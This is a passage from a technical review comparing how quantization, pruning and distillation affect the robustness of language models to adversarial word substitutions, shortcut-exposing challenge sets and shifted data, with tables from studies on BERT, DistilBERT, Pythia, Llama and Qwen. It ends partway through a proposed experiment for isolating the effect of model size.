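Quantization did little harm to either model. Pruning and distillation lowered Llama's score by 7% to 27%, while no method lowered Qwen's by more than 4%. Wanda with the 2:4 pattern halved Llama's AdvGLUE score but lowered Qwen's by only 5.6 points. The study does not explain this difference, and comparing the distilled models does not help, because Llama and Qwen were distilled by different methods.

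The SmoothQuant scores are probably too high. For every other compressed model, the published average for unfamiliar material gives ToolE half the weight and the other two tests a quarter each. SmoothQuant's average weights all three equally, which raises its score because ToolE is its weakest result. With the usual weighting, SmoothQuant would keep about 94% of Llama's robustness and 101% of Qwen's.

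The headline score also makes the Minitron students look more vulnerable to altered text than they are. They kept 96% and 93% of Llama's score on that part of the test, and most of their drop in the headline score came from ToolE, where Llama scored 68.5 and the students 24.9 and 18.7. All the Llama versions scored between 70.3 and 71.0 on the reworded instructions, so nearly all the variation in resistance to altered text comes from the 912 examples in AdvGLUE.

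von Rad and colleagues also compared robustness with how well each compressed model kept its general abilities, namely knowledge, reasoning, use of several languages and following instructions. Across the 17 combinations of method and model, the rank correlation with retained performance was between 0.73 and 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness and ethics. Safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) had no significant correlation with it.

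Some of the correlation between ability and robustness could arise because Qwen kept more of both than Llama did. Ranking the methods within each model, with equal weight on the four abilities, gives a correlation of about 0.90 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen. The Qwen correlation is not statistically significant with only eight versions of the model. For Llama at least, methods that preserved more ability also tended to preserve more robustness.

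This appears to contradict the BERT results, in which ordinary accuracy hardly changed while HANS scores fell. But UniComp's robustness score is not adjusted for each model's accuracy on clean versions of the same tasks. A compressed model that has become worse at tool requests or medical cases in general will also lose robustness points, which would produce a correlation even if compression had no separate effect on resistance to altered text.

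## Training methods that make small models more robust

Du and colleagues found that pruned models lost accuracy faster on hard MNLI examples than on easy ones. Based on this finding, they developed Robust Model Compression (RMC), which discourages the small model from making very confident predictions on examples that a shortcut could solve.

### Softer answers on easy examples

RMC first estimates how difficult each training example is. Du and colleagues take the variance, v, of its loss across versions of BERT-base pruned to five sparsity levels, as in their search for hard examples, and convert it into a difficulty score:

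d = α + (1 − α) · (v − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

V_min and V_max are the smallest and largest variances in the training set, so d ranges from α for the easiest example to 1 for the hardest. They set α to 0.5 for MNLI, 0.3 for FEVER and 0.2 for QQP, using the gap between easy and hard examples in ordinary development data. They did not tune α on the challenge sets.

In the second stage, a fine-tuned BERT-base acts as the teacher, and RMC softens its probabilities p according to the difficulty of the example:

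s_j = p_j^d / Σ_k p_k^d

Suppose the teacher gives the three MNLI labels 95%, 4% and 1%.

| Difficulty d | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hardest) | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 88.8% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 (easiest) | 76.5% | 15.7% | 7.8% |

Raising the probabilities to the power d has the same effect as a temperature of 1/d, so RMC is distillation with a separate temperature for each example. The student's loss gives 90% of the weight to matching the softened probabilities and 10% to the correct label. Pruned models are fine-tuned with the same loss while weights are removed.

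Du and colleagues compared RMC with five other methods: ordinary fine-tuning, distillation without softening, uniform softening (d = 0.9 for every example), focal loss, and JTT ("just train twice"). Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already answers confidently, and JTT gives more weight to those that a first model got wrong.

| Training method | MiniLM, MNLI (%) | MiniLM, HANS (%) | 40% sparsity, MNLI (%) | 40% sparsity, HANS (%) |
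|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 |
| Distillation | 83.1 | 53.7 | 84.1 | 56.2 |
| Uniform softening | 82.7 | 53.8 | 84.2 | 56.5 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 55.6 | 84.0 | 56.7 |
| JTT | 82.8 | 55.7 | 83.8 | 56.3 |
| RMC | 83.7 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 58.6 |

RMC closed about three quarters of each model's HANS gap to BERT-base without lowering MNLI accuracy. BERT-base scored 59.8% on HANS, not far above the 50% a model would get by relying on the shortcut alone. MiniLM's 6.4-point gain is too large to be explained by random variation in fine-tuning, but RMC's lead of about two points over the next best method could be due to chance.

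The gains on other challenge sets varied. On the first symmetric FEVER set, the pruned model rose from 57.2% to 61.9%, above BERT's 58.9%. On the Quora part of PAWS, it rose from 32.4% to 34.3%, about BERT's level and still far below chance.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from softening each example by a different amount. Du and colleagues describe uniform softening as equally strong, but they set it to 0.9, which is light, while RMC goes down to 0.5 on MNLI. If most examples have low variance, RMC softens the average answer much more than the uniform control does. A fairer control would soften every example by RMC's average amount.

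The main drawback is the extra training time, since the method requires producing five pruned models and calculating every example's loss on each before the final training begins. Du and colleagues did not run a word-substitution attack on the resulting models.

### Texts written to expose disagreement

Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh (2021), in *MATE-KD*, extend distillation to texts outside the training set. Their method hides each token of a training text with a probability of 30%, and the generator, a pretrained model that fills in missing words, completes the gaps to produce an altered text X′. Training then alternates between two steps:

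- adjust the generator to maximize KL(T(X′), S(X′))
- adjust the student to minimize ⅓ · label loss + ⅓ · distillation loss + ⅓ · KL(T(X′), S(X′))

T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and KL is the divergence Σ p log(p / q) used in ordinary distillation. In an invented example, the generator can fill a gap in a review with either of two words. With the first word, the teacher is 90% sure that the review is negative and the student is 88% sure, so the divergence is 0.002. With the second, the teacher is still 90% sure but the student is only 60% sure, so the divergence is 0.23. Training makes the generator more likely to choose the second word, then moves the student's probability towards the teacher's 90%.

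The altered text doesn't have to keep its original label, because the teacher supplies a new one. In one review the generator changed a director's "previous films" to "previous mistakes", and the method can still use the altered review. Relabeling avoids the main weakness of synonym attacks, but if the altered text fools the teacher, the student learns the teacher's mistake.

Li and colleagues, who built the pooled TextFooler test, combined MATE-KD with a gradual form of distillation. In the first phase of their method, Combined-KD, the student matches a scaled-down version of the teacher's logits on both original and altered texts:

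loss = MSE(t · T(X), S(X)) + MSE(t · T(X′), S(X′))

Here T and S are logits, MSE is the mean squared difference between them, and t rises from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. If the teacher's logits are 4, 2 and −1, the targets in the third pass, when t is 0.3, are 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3. These give probabilities of 56%, 31% and 13% instead of the teacher's 88%, 12% and 1%. In the second phase, the student trains only on the original texts and their correct labels.

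Both groups tested six-layer DistilRoBERTa students taught by RoBERTa-large. Rashid and colleagues report that MATE-KD raised the HANS score from 58.9% to 66.6%. Li and colleagues report a rise from 58.6% to 63.6% for the same method, and to 68.6% for Combined-KD. The teacher scored 78.2%. The two MATE-KD results differ by three points, so scores can vary between experiments, which makes Combined-KD's lead less certain. Both groups' baseline is a student fine-tuned on the task without a teacher, so the gains include the effect of ordinary distillation.

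Combined-KD's BERT student nearly matched its teacher on the pooled TextFooler test and beat MATE-KD's student by an average of 0.7 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from CoLA, whose labels are the least reliable after a word swap. With RoBERTa, the lead was 0.4 points. Neither paper reports a direct attack on these students, so their after-attack accuracy in the sense used for BERT and DistilBERT is unknown.

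Rashid and colleagues also measured how much of MATE-KD's benefit depends on training the generator. On MNLI, ordinary distillation reached 84.1% clean accuracy, an untrained generator raised it to 85.3%, and the full method reached 85.8%. Most of the gain came from more varied text, and training the generator adversarially added half a point. They did not repeat this comparison on HANS.

The extra computation comes from training one more network and running the teacher and student on every altered text. Combined-KD also needs many passes through the data, 40 on MNLI and 210 on the smallest datasets.

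### Fine-tuning on attacked texts

A more direct approach is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on attacked versions of its training texts. *RoSearch* applied it to BERT and to two students that had already been distilled. For the students, the fine-tuning used only the correct labels, without the teacher, on the reasoning that a teacher vulnerable to attack has nothing useful to add.

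Each pair of numbers below is the accuracy before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The last column, calculated from these pairs, is the share of inputs an attacker would have to alter before the fine-tuned model made fewer mistakes overall than the original.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 92.3 → 92.1 | 12.4 → 21.3 | 2% |
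| SST-2, BERT-PKD | 90.7 → 83.7 | 6.2 → 14.0 | 47% |
| SST-2, AdaBERT | 89.0 → 73.4 | 7.1 → 22.0 | 51% |
| AG News, BERT-base | 95.0 → 94.0 | 27.0 → 35.8 | 10% |
| AG News, BERT-PKD | 94.8 → 90.0 | 18.7 → 19.3 | 89% |

Adversarial training made both BERT and the students more robust, but BERT lost almost no clean accuracy, while the students lost much more. AdaBERT was slightly harder to fool than the adversarially trained BERT, but it misclassified more than a quarter of ordinary sentences. Few applications face attacks on half of their inputs, so this trade-off would not suit most developers. The result fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training works poorly on small image networks, although BERT-PKD, with 67 million parameters, is not very small. Dropping the teacher may also have contributed, because much of the students' clean accuracy had come from the teacher's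 signal.

### Searching for a robust architecture

*RoSearch* went on to look for student designs that resist attacks without adversarial training. A student in its search consists of three to eight copies of a block. Each block is a small graph of up to four layers, which may be convolutions, attention layers or gated linear units, connected in any order. An evolutionary search keeps a population of 100 designs. At each step it draws two at random, deletes the one with the lower score and adds a slightly altered copy of the other. The score is

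fitness = clean accuracy + after-attack accuracy − 2 × parameters in millions

The search distilled every candidate from BERT for 15 passes through the data and attacked each candidate directly with TextFooler. It ran on about sixteen V100 GPUs.

The chosen SST-2 model has 24 million parameters, 84.1% clean accuracy and 45.8% after-attack accuracy. The AG News model has 16.9 million parameters, 90.3% clean accuracy and 47.8% after-attack accuracy. BERT's after-attack accuracy is much lower, at 12.4% on SST-2 and 27.0% on AG News. On SST-2, the chosen model's clean accuracy is 8.2 points below BERT's and 4.9 points below that of AdaBERT, which is about a quarter the size of the chosen model, although the abstract describes the drop in clean accuracy as low. The chosen model would still have higher overall accuracy than AdaBERT once an attacker altered about 11% of the inputs.

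AdaBERT scores higher on *RoSearch*'s published formula (89.0 + 7.1 − 12.8 = 83.3) than the SST-2 model *RoSearch* chose (84.1 + 45.8 − 48 = 81.9). *RoSearch* notes that models with similar scores can differ in accuracy and robustness, so the researchers may have picked a robust one from several with similar scores.

A larger concern is that *RoSearch* used TextFooler both to select the models and to test them. One way selection can inflate a score is through luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The paper describes no separate data for the final test, so this probably happened to some extent. But if each score came from 1,000 texts, its standard error would be about 1.6 points, and even the best of a thousand equally good designs would look only about five points better than it was. That is too little to explain a gain of nearly 40 points over AdaBERT.

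The search may instead have found designs that mislead TextFooler's word ranking but are still easy to fool by other means, as may be true of post-training quantized BERT. *RoSearch* reports no other attack on the chosen models, and the defences that Zhang and colleagues compared ranked in a different order under BERT-Attack than under TextFooler. The 45.8% is therefore good evidence that the models resist TextFooler, but weak evidence that they resist word substitution in general.

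*RoSearch* also found that, among the designs it searched, a moderate number of attention layers correlated with higher robustness and lower clean accuracy, while ordinary convolutions correlated with lower robustness and higher clean accuracy. These correlations come from one search on one dataset.

### Robust teachers in images and in text

If a student model could inherit its teacher's robustness, a developer would need to run adversarial training only once. In *RoSearch*, an adversarially trained BERT teacher raised AdaBERT's after-attack accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 7.3%. Results on images are more encouraging. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained students on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked them by changing pixel values in 20 small steps.

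They compared two procedures. In the first, the student learns only from clean images, as in ordinary distillation. In the second, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), the student sees an altered image and must reproduce the teacher's answer to the clean one:

minimize KL(S(x + δ), T(x))

δ is the disturbance within a fixed size limit that most increases the student's own error, and the procedure recalculates it as the student changes. The student was MobileNetV2, which has 2.3 million parameters. The first three rows use CIFAR-10 and the last uses CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. All numbers are accuracy under attack.

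| Teacher | Teacher (%) | Student, clean images (%) | Student, ARD (%) | Same network, adversarial training without a teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 44.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 | 46.9 |
| WideResNet, TRADES training | 56.6 | 21.7 | 50.4 | 46.9 |
| WideResNet | 45.8 | 5.5 | – | 46.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 22.8 |

The student of the robust ResNet18 teacher gained most of its teacher's robustness by training on clean images alone. This robustness came from the teacher, since a student of an ordinary ResNet18 had 0% robust accuracy. However, the robust teacher's student had a clean accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 93.5% for the ordinary teacher's student. Students of the larger teachers gained much less robustness, although the two larger teachers trained on CIFAR-10 were more robust than ResNet18. ARD recovered most of the missing robustness.

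Robustness transferred through clean images was also easily lost. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the correct label 5% of the weight in the loss, the student's accuracy under attack fell from 38.2% to 9.7%. RMC gives the label 10% of the weight and MATE-KD gives it a third, so methods like these might transfer little robustness even from a robust teacher.

These results make the *RoSearch* failure less surprising. BERT has about 17 times as many parameters as AdaBERT, and WideResNet has 20 times as many as MobileNetV2. BERT's adversarial training had also added only nine points, so the student had little robustness to inherit. *RoSearch* also gained little from adding attacked texts to the distillation data, but those texts came from the teacher's adversarial training. When Goldblum and colleagues added images made to fool the teacher, the student's accuracy under attack rose only from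 38.2% to 38.3%. ARD succeeds with examples made to fool the student, which *RoSearch* did not try during distillation.

The computation required is one obstacle to using adversarial distillation on text. ARD took 41 hours, compared with 5 for clean distillation, although a faster variant reached 37.1% with the TRADES teacher in about the same time as clean distillation. TextFooler needs about 113 queries to attack AdaBERT on one SST-2 sentence, so attacking all 67,000 training sentences would take about 7.6 million queries per pass through the data. MATE-KD's generator needs much less computation because it produces an altered text in one step. Unlike MATE-KD, ARD trains the student to match the teacher's answer on the original input. This is safe for pixel shifts, which preserve the correct answer, but not for the many word substitutions that change it.

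Later image research has kept this idea and refined the student's training targets. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes one method that uses the teacher's predictions on clean images to guide the student on both clean and altered images, and another that uses two teachers, one accurate and one robust. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarizes recent work as showing that adversarial training creates robustness and distillation transfers it efficiently. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness, so choosing a teacher remains difficult.

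*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that distilling from several robust teachers can produce a more robust student than distilling from one.

### Teachers trained to avoid shortcuts

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained BERT and T5 models of several sizes on MNLI and QQP, and image models on two photograph datasets, using eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. For each method, they compared the teacher, a smaller student distilled from it, and a model of the student's size trained with the same method but without a teacher.

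The students relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, scoring on average 5.1 points lower on familiar data and 7.3 points lower on challenge data. The models trained without a teacher did about as well on challenge data as the distilled ones, within a point on the text tasks. Distillation mainly improved accuracy on familiar data. RMC and MATE-KD used a teacher to raise HANS scores, but mostly compared with students that had no protection against shortcuts. A teacher seems to add little when the small model already trains with such protection.

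Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies, and the table gives the student's average deficit to its teacher with each.

| Training | Deficit on familiar data (points) | Deficit on challenge data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Cleaner training data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Distillation through intermediate sizes | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

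The first remedy is to filter or rebalance the training data so that shortcuts no longer predict the label, then train both teacher and student on the result. The second is to distil the largest model into the next size down, then that one into the next, which takes several training runs. The third is to copy the teacher's first few layers into the student, as BERT-PKD does.

The study also reports that ordinary distillation widened the gap between familiar and challenge accuracy by 12.7 points. That figure is inconsistent with the reported losses of 5.1 points on familiar data and 7.3 on challenge data, which would widen the gap by only 2.2 points. The challenge-data losses are more reliable, and on those the best remedy removed about a quarter of the loss from ordinary distillation.

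## Whether size or training explains the differences

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng and colleagues found that distilled students did worse than their teachers on challenge data, but equally small models trained without a teacher did about as badly. This suggests that small size is part of the problem. Under attack, however, models of the same size can differ greatly in robustness.

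### Two hypotheses and what they predict

The size hypothesis is that a small network has only enough capacity to learn the easiest patterns in its training data, so any small model will be fragile. The training hypothesis is that the fragility comes from how the model was made, whether from the text it learned from, the targets it imitated, or the fine-tuning it had after compression, so a small model trained differently could be robust.

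| Comparison | If size is the cause | If training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size, different training | Similar robustness | Different robustness |
| Different size, same training | Larger models are more robust | Similar robustness |

Size and training could each explain part of the differences. They could also interact, if a better training method helps only models above a certain size.

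### Four six-layer models with 66 million parameters

Du and colleagues compared DistilBERT and MiniLM with two models of the same size that were trained without a teacher. One was a truncated BERT, made by keeping the bottom six layers of BERT-base and fine-tuning them. The other was a six-layer BERT pretrained from scratch.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Relative bias, MNLI | Relative bias, FEVER | Relative bias, QQP | Average |
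|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 1.289 | 1.183 | 1.006 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 1.309 | 1.137 | 1.039 | 1.162 |
| Truncated BERT | 80.8 | 51.6 | 1.247 | 1.163 | 1.056 | 1.155 |
| Small BERT, from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 1.229 | 1.115 | 1.045 | 1.130 |

Du and colleagues conclude from the distilled models' higher averages that compression plays a significant role in these models' low robustness, but the results support a much weaker claim. The small BERT was neither distilled nor truncated, yet its relative bias is 0.130 above BERT-base's value of 1, compared with 0.162 for MiniLM. An uncompressed model therefore shows about four fifths of MiniLM's excess. The truncated BERT and DistilBERT differ by only 0.004, and Du and colleagues report no spread for their three runs.

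Clean accuracy accounts for part of the remaining differences. MiniLM looks more biased than the truncated BERT because it is better at MNLI. All four models score near chance on HANS, where relative bias is misleading. If they had all scored exactly 51.6% there, MiniLM's relative bias on MNLI would be 1.308 and the truncated BERT's 1.247, almost exactly the published values.

The FEVER results are the best evidence for Du and colleagues' reading. The small BERT had the highest ordinary accuracy of the four models (85.8%) and the highest scores on both symmetric sets. It led the next best model by 1.3 points on one symmetric set and 1.9 on the other, about one standard error each.

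### Weight count, depth and precision

"Size" can mean a model's weight count, layer count or storage, and compression methods change these separately. At 40% sparsity, the magnitude-pruned BERT-base matched the six-layer models in weight count but not in depth, and its average relative bias was 1.101, lower than that of any of the four six-layer models. Even at 70% sparsity, with 32.7 million weights, the average was 1.127. Weight count alone therefore cannot explain the six-layer models' scores. The pruned models had more layers and also kept weights from BERT-base's own pretraining, so this comparison does not show which of the two helped.

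Depth alone does not explain the differences either. The six-layer models that Xu and colleagues tested kept between 4.4% and 8.3% accuracy on MNLI under attack, depending only on how they were trained, and the best of them matched its 12-layer teacher. Two 8-bit models with the same number of weights kept 6.8% and 40.2%, so neither weight count nor precision determines the result. These attack scores support the training explanation more than Du and colleagues' challenge-set scores do, although all but the 40.2% are close to zero.

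### Worst-group accuracy in 18 compression settings

*Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2023) tests 18 ways of compressing BERT-base. It covers seven small models that it classes as distilled, four levels of head pruning, three kinds of 8-bit quantization and four versions of vocabulary transfer, which replaces BERT's list of tokens with one suited to the task's texts. It averages the results of five training runs for each.

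They measure worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group when the test set is divided by correct label and some other attribute. For MNLI, the attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In their training set, 76% of the hypotheses with such a word are contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 examples have both such a word and the label entailment. A model that relies on negation words does badly on that rare group but loses hardly any average accuracy.

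Worst-group accuracy, like a challenge-set score, is measured on the same texts for every model, whereas an attack searches for changes that would fool the model. Unlike in a challenge set, the difficult examples come from the original dataset.

Gee and colleagues also used CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model labels neutral or toxic. The comments are grouped by whether they mention a demographic identity such as Muslim or female. SCOTUS consists of US Supreme Court opinions that the model sorts by subject. The opinions are grouped by whether the decision was liberal or conservative. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

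| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | SCOTUS, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 82.6 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| BERT-medium | 41 | 79.0 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 38.2 |
| BERT-small | 29 | 75.9 | 47.4 | 55.4 | 40.8 |
| BERT-mini | 11 | 72.6 | 40.5 | 56.5 | 0 |
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 64.9 | 19.3 | 54.3 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | 67 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 50.4 | 46.4 |
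| TinyBERT, six layers | 67 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 52.7 | 29.8 |
| Post-training quantization (dynamic) | 109 | 76.7 | 58.5 | 37.0 | 3.3 |
| Quantization-aware training | 109 | 79.4 | 57.3 | 60.2 | 43.2 |

On MNLI, worst-group accuracy fell steadily from BERT-base to BERT-tiny, as expected if size explains the differences. It fell by 45 points while average accuracy fell by only 18, so a general loss of ability explains only part of the drop. On CivilComments, average accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% at every size, and worst-group accuracy was slightly higher in the small models. Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT-base overfits this dataset and that a smaller model generalizes better.

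The zeros on SCOTUS are less dramatic than they look, because a model can score zero by getting three test opinions wrong. The smallest of the 22 groups has only three test opinions, and five groups have six or fewer. Gee and colleagues instead attribute the zeros to the models being too small to fit the minority groups.

DistilBERT and the six-layer TinyBERT have the same number of parameters, yet their scores on the worst MNLI group differ by 14 points. When Gee and colleagues tried to reproduce TinyBERT by distilling it again on Wikipedia text, their version scored 54.0%, below DistilBERT. They suspect that the published TinyBERT weights had also been distilled on MNLI. If so, the gap comes from TinyBERT's earlier exposure to MNLI, and is weaker evidence for the training hypothesis than it first appears. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a ready-made TinyBERT, so their MNLI comparison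 may give it the same advantage.

The quantized models provide a further test of whether size explains the differences. Gee and colleagues list them at 24 million parameters, but their files are about 181 megabytes, which fits 24 million numbers at 32 bits and another 85 million at 8 bits. The listed count seems to leave out the quantized weights, which would mean the models have as many parameters as BERT-base. Post-training quantization lowered the score in the worst CivilComments group by 15 points, while quantization-aware training raised it by eight. Under TextFooler, Xu and colleagues found that post-training quantization did better than quantization-aware training. A compression method can therefore help a model on one robustness test and hurt it on another, which a single verdict on robustness would hide.

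Gee and colleagues also deleted individual weights from BERT-base. At 40% sparsity, the pruned model scored 67.3% in the worst MNLI group, three points above the full model and nine above DistilBERT. At 80% sparsity, it scored 40.3%. As in Du and colleagues' results, a 12-layer model with scattered deletions did better than a six-layer model with a similar number of weights.

### BERTs of different sizes, fine-tuned alike

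*Generalization in NLI* (2021) fine-tuned six sizes of BERT on MNLI with each of two training programs and tested them on HANS. Each result is an average of at least three runs.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, program 1 | HANS, program 1 | MNLI, program 2 | HANS, program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
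| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |

Models with up to 42 million parameters all scored about what they would get by following the word-overlap shortcut, so their HANS scores cannot be used to rank them. Above that size, larger models did much better. But changing the training program moved BERT-base's HANS score by 15 points and its MNLI score by only 0.3. The 15-point change is larger than the gap of 7.6 to 8.6 points between Du and colleagues' BERT-base and their six-layer models.

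The second training program raised HANS scores substantially only for BERT-base and BERT-large, while the small models gained at most 1.3 points. Size and training therefore interact, since better training helped only models with enough capacity. The robustness lost in compression therefore also depends on how well the teacher was trained. A student at 52% would have lost 17 points relative to a teacher at 69%.

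Longer training can also help. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) followed five sizes of BERT through fine-tuning on a similar task. Reliance on the overlap shortcut fell gradually during training, and the larger models ended up relying on it much less. Du and colleagues gave every model the same five passes through the data, which makes the comparison uniform but may stop some models at an earlier stage of this decline than others.

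Gee and colleagues class both sets of small BERTs as distilled from BERT-base, whereas *Generalization in NLI* treats them as ordinary, smaller BERTs. If they were distilled, the models differ in training as well as size.

### Attacks on models of different sizes

*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) attacked four sizes of BERT on SQuAD, a dataset in which the model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. After the attack, BERT-tiny gave exactly the right phrase 11.82% of the time and BERT-large 14.25%. The paper concludes that deeper models are better protected, but BERT-large scored only 2.4 points higher with roughly 77 times as many parameters, and part of that gain may reflect its better answers before the attack. The table also reports F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and so should never be lower than the exact-match score. The printed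 F1 values are about half as large, so all of these numbers are weak evidence.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided most of these problems. They used the ten Pythia language models, which share an architecture and were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, and fine-tuned each one as a classifier on 20,000 examples per task. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, whose pretraining is less well documented.

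Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens to the text and improves them over several rounds. In each round, it uses the model's gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens and keeps the best one. Unlike TextFooler, GCG needs access to the weights. The added tokens are usually gibberish, so the original text and its correct label stay intact. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. To avoid success rates near 0% or 100%, they ran ten rounds on three of the tasks, including film reviews and spam, and two on the other three.

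The effect of size varied by task. On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference to robustness, although the largest model's clean accuracy was about eight points higher than the smallest's. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger models were more robust on IMDB and on judging which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful, but not on spam.

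*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024), an earlier workshop paper, reported "little to no benefit" from size without defences. The later version, presented at a conference in 2025, makes the more moderate claim that larger models are not consistently more robust. This study is the best available test of models of different sizes trained alike, and it contradicts the simple size hypothesis. But its largest model is 1,500 times the size of its smallest, and none of its models had been compressed. A distilled BERT is about half the size of its teacher, a difference small enough that variation between tasks could hide any effect of size.

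Howe and colleagues also trained the classifiers on attacked texts, adding 200 new ones each round. With enough rounds, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against models of every size, and accuracy on unaltered texts usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. Small size therefore did not prevent adversarial training from working here, unlike in the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues or in *RoSearch*, where the students lost much of their clean accuracy. After training on attacks at the end of a text, larger models were better than small ones at resisting attacks placed slightly earlier, but no model learned to resist attacks at the beginning.

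### Pretraining data

Models of similar size can also differ in their pretraining data. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained on more text with a revised procedure. *EFSG* (2020) tested both models on sentences that an evolutionary search had generated to fool classifiers.

| Model | Fooling sentences misclassified, CoLA (%) | Fooling sentences misclassified, MRPC (%) |
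|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 84 | 77 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 46 |

RoBERTa-base is about a third of the size of BERT-large and was fooled far less often. Compared with BERT-base, BERT-large did better on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, and worse on CoLA. Changing the pretraining mattered more than tripling the size. However, *EFSG* reused sentences from its earlier tests instead of searching for new ones against each model, so RoBERTa may have done better partly because it differs from the models those sentences were made to fool.

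Hendrycks and colleagues measured how size, distillation and pretraining data affect models' performance on ordinary text from new sources. Their evidence that distillation does harm comes from reading comprehension, where they trained models on questions about articles from either CNN or the *Daily Mail* and tested them on both. Scores are the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Trained on | Tested on | DistilBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
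|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | CNN | 45.0 | 53.2 | 67.2 | 71.5 |
| *Daily Mail* | CNN | 43.9 | 51.8 | 65.5 | 73.0 |
| *Daily Mail* | *Daily Mail* | 36.7 | 48.2 | 61.2 | 73.0 |
| CNN | *Daily Mail* | 34.8 | 46.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the first and last rows. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when it moved from CNN to the *Daily Mail*, BERT-base lost 6.6 and BERT-large 7.4, while RoBERTa gained 0.7. But Hendrycks and colleagues also note that the *Daily Mail* questions are harder for the three BERT models whatever their training data. Keeping the test set fixed and changing the training source gives a fairer comparison. Averaged over the two test sets, training on the other source lowered scores by 1.5 points for DistilBERT and BERT-base and by 1.6 for BERT-large. On this dataset, neither distillation nor size made much difference to this loss.

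Other results in the same study are mixed. When trained on telephone conversations from MNLI and tested on letters, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points and BERT-base gained 0.9. On restaurant reviews of cuisines absent from the training data, DistilBERT gained about half a point on average and BERT-base lost 0.8. RoBERTa's advantage is more consistent. It lost 2.8 points when moving from short film reviews to long ones, while BERT-large, which is about the same size, lost 5.3.

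Training on more text does not fully explain that advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that models built on GloVe word vectors were far less robust than BERT, although GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on 3 billion. RoBERTa was also worse than BERT-large at recognising unfamiliar text. With the threshold set to catch 95% of such text, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 43.0% of ordinary reviews and BERT-large 30.5%.

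Pretraining may also affect how much size matters. Howe and colleagues found smaller differences between model sizes in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, and suspect this is partly because Qwen2.5 was trained on a very large dataset, much of it generated by larger models. In *UNICOMP*, pruning harmed Llama much more than Qwen, although the two models are similar in size.

### An experiment that would isolate size

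None of these studies varies size alone while also testing compressed models under attack. A suitable experiment could start with three networks pretrained from scratch on the same text for the same number of passes:

- 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers, about 110 million parameters (BERT-base)
- 12 layers with vectors of 576 numbers, about 66 million
- 6 layers with vectors of 768 numbers, about 66 million

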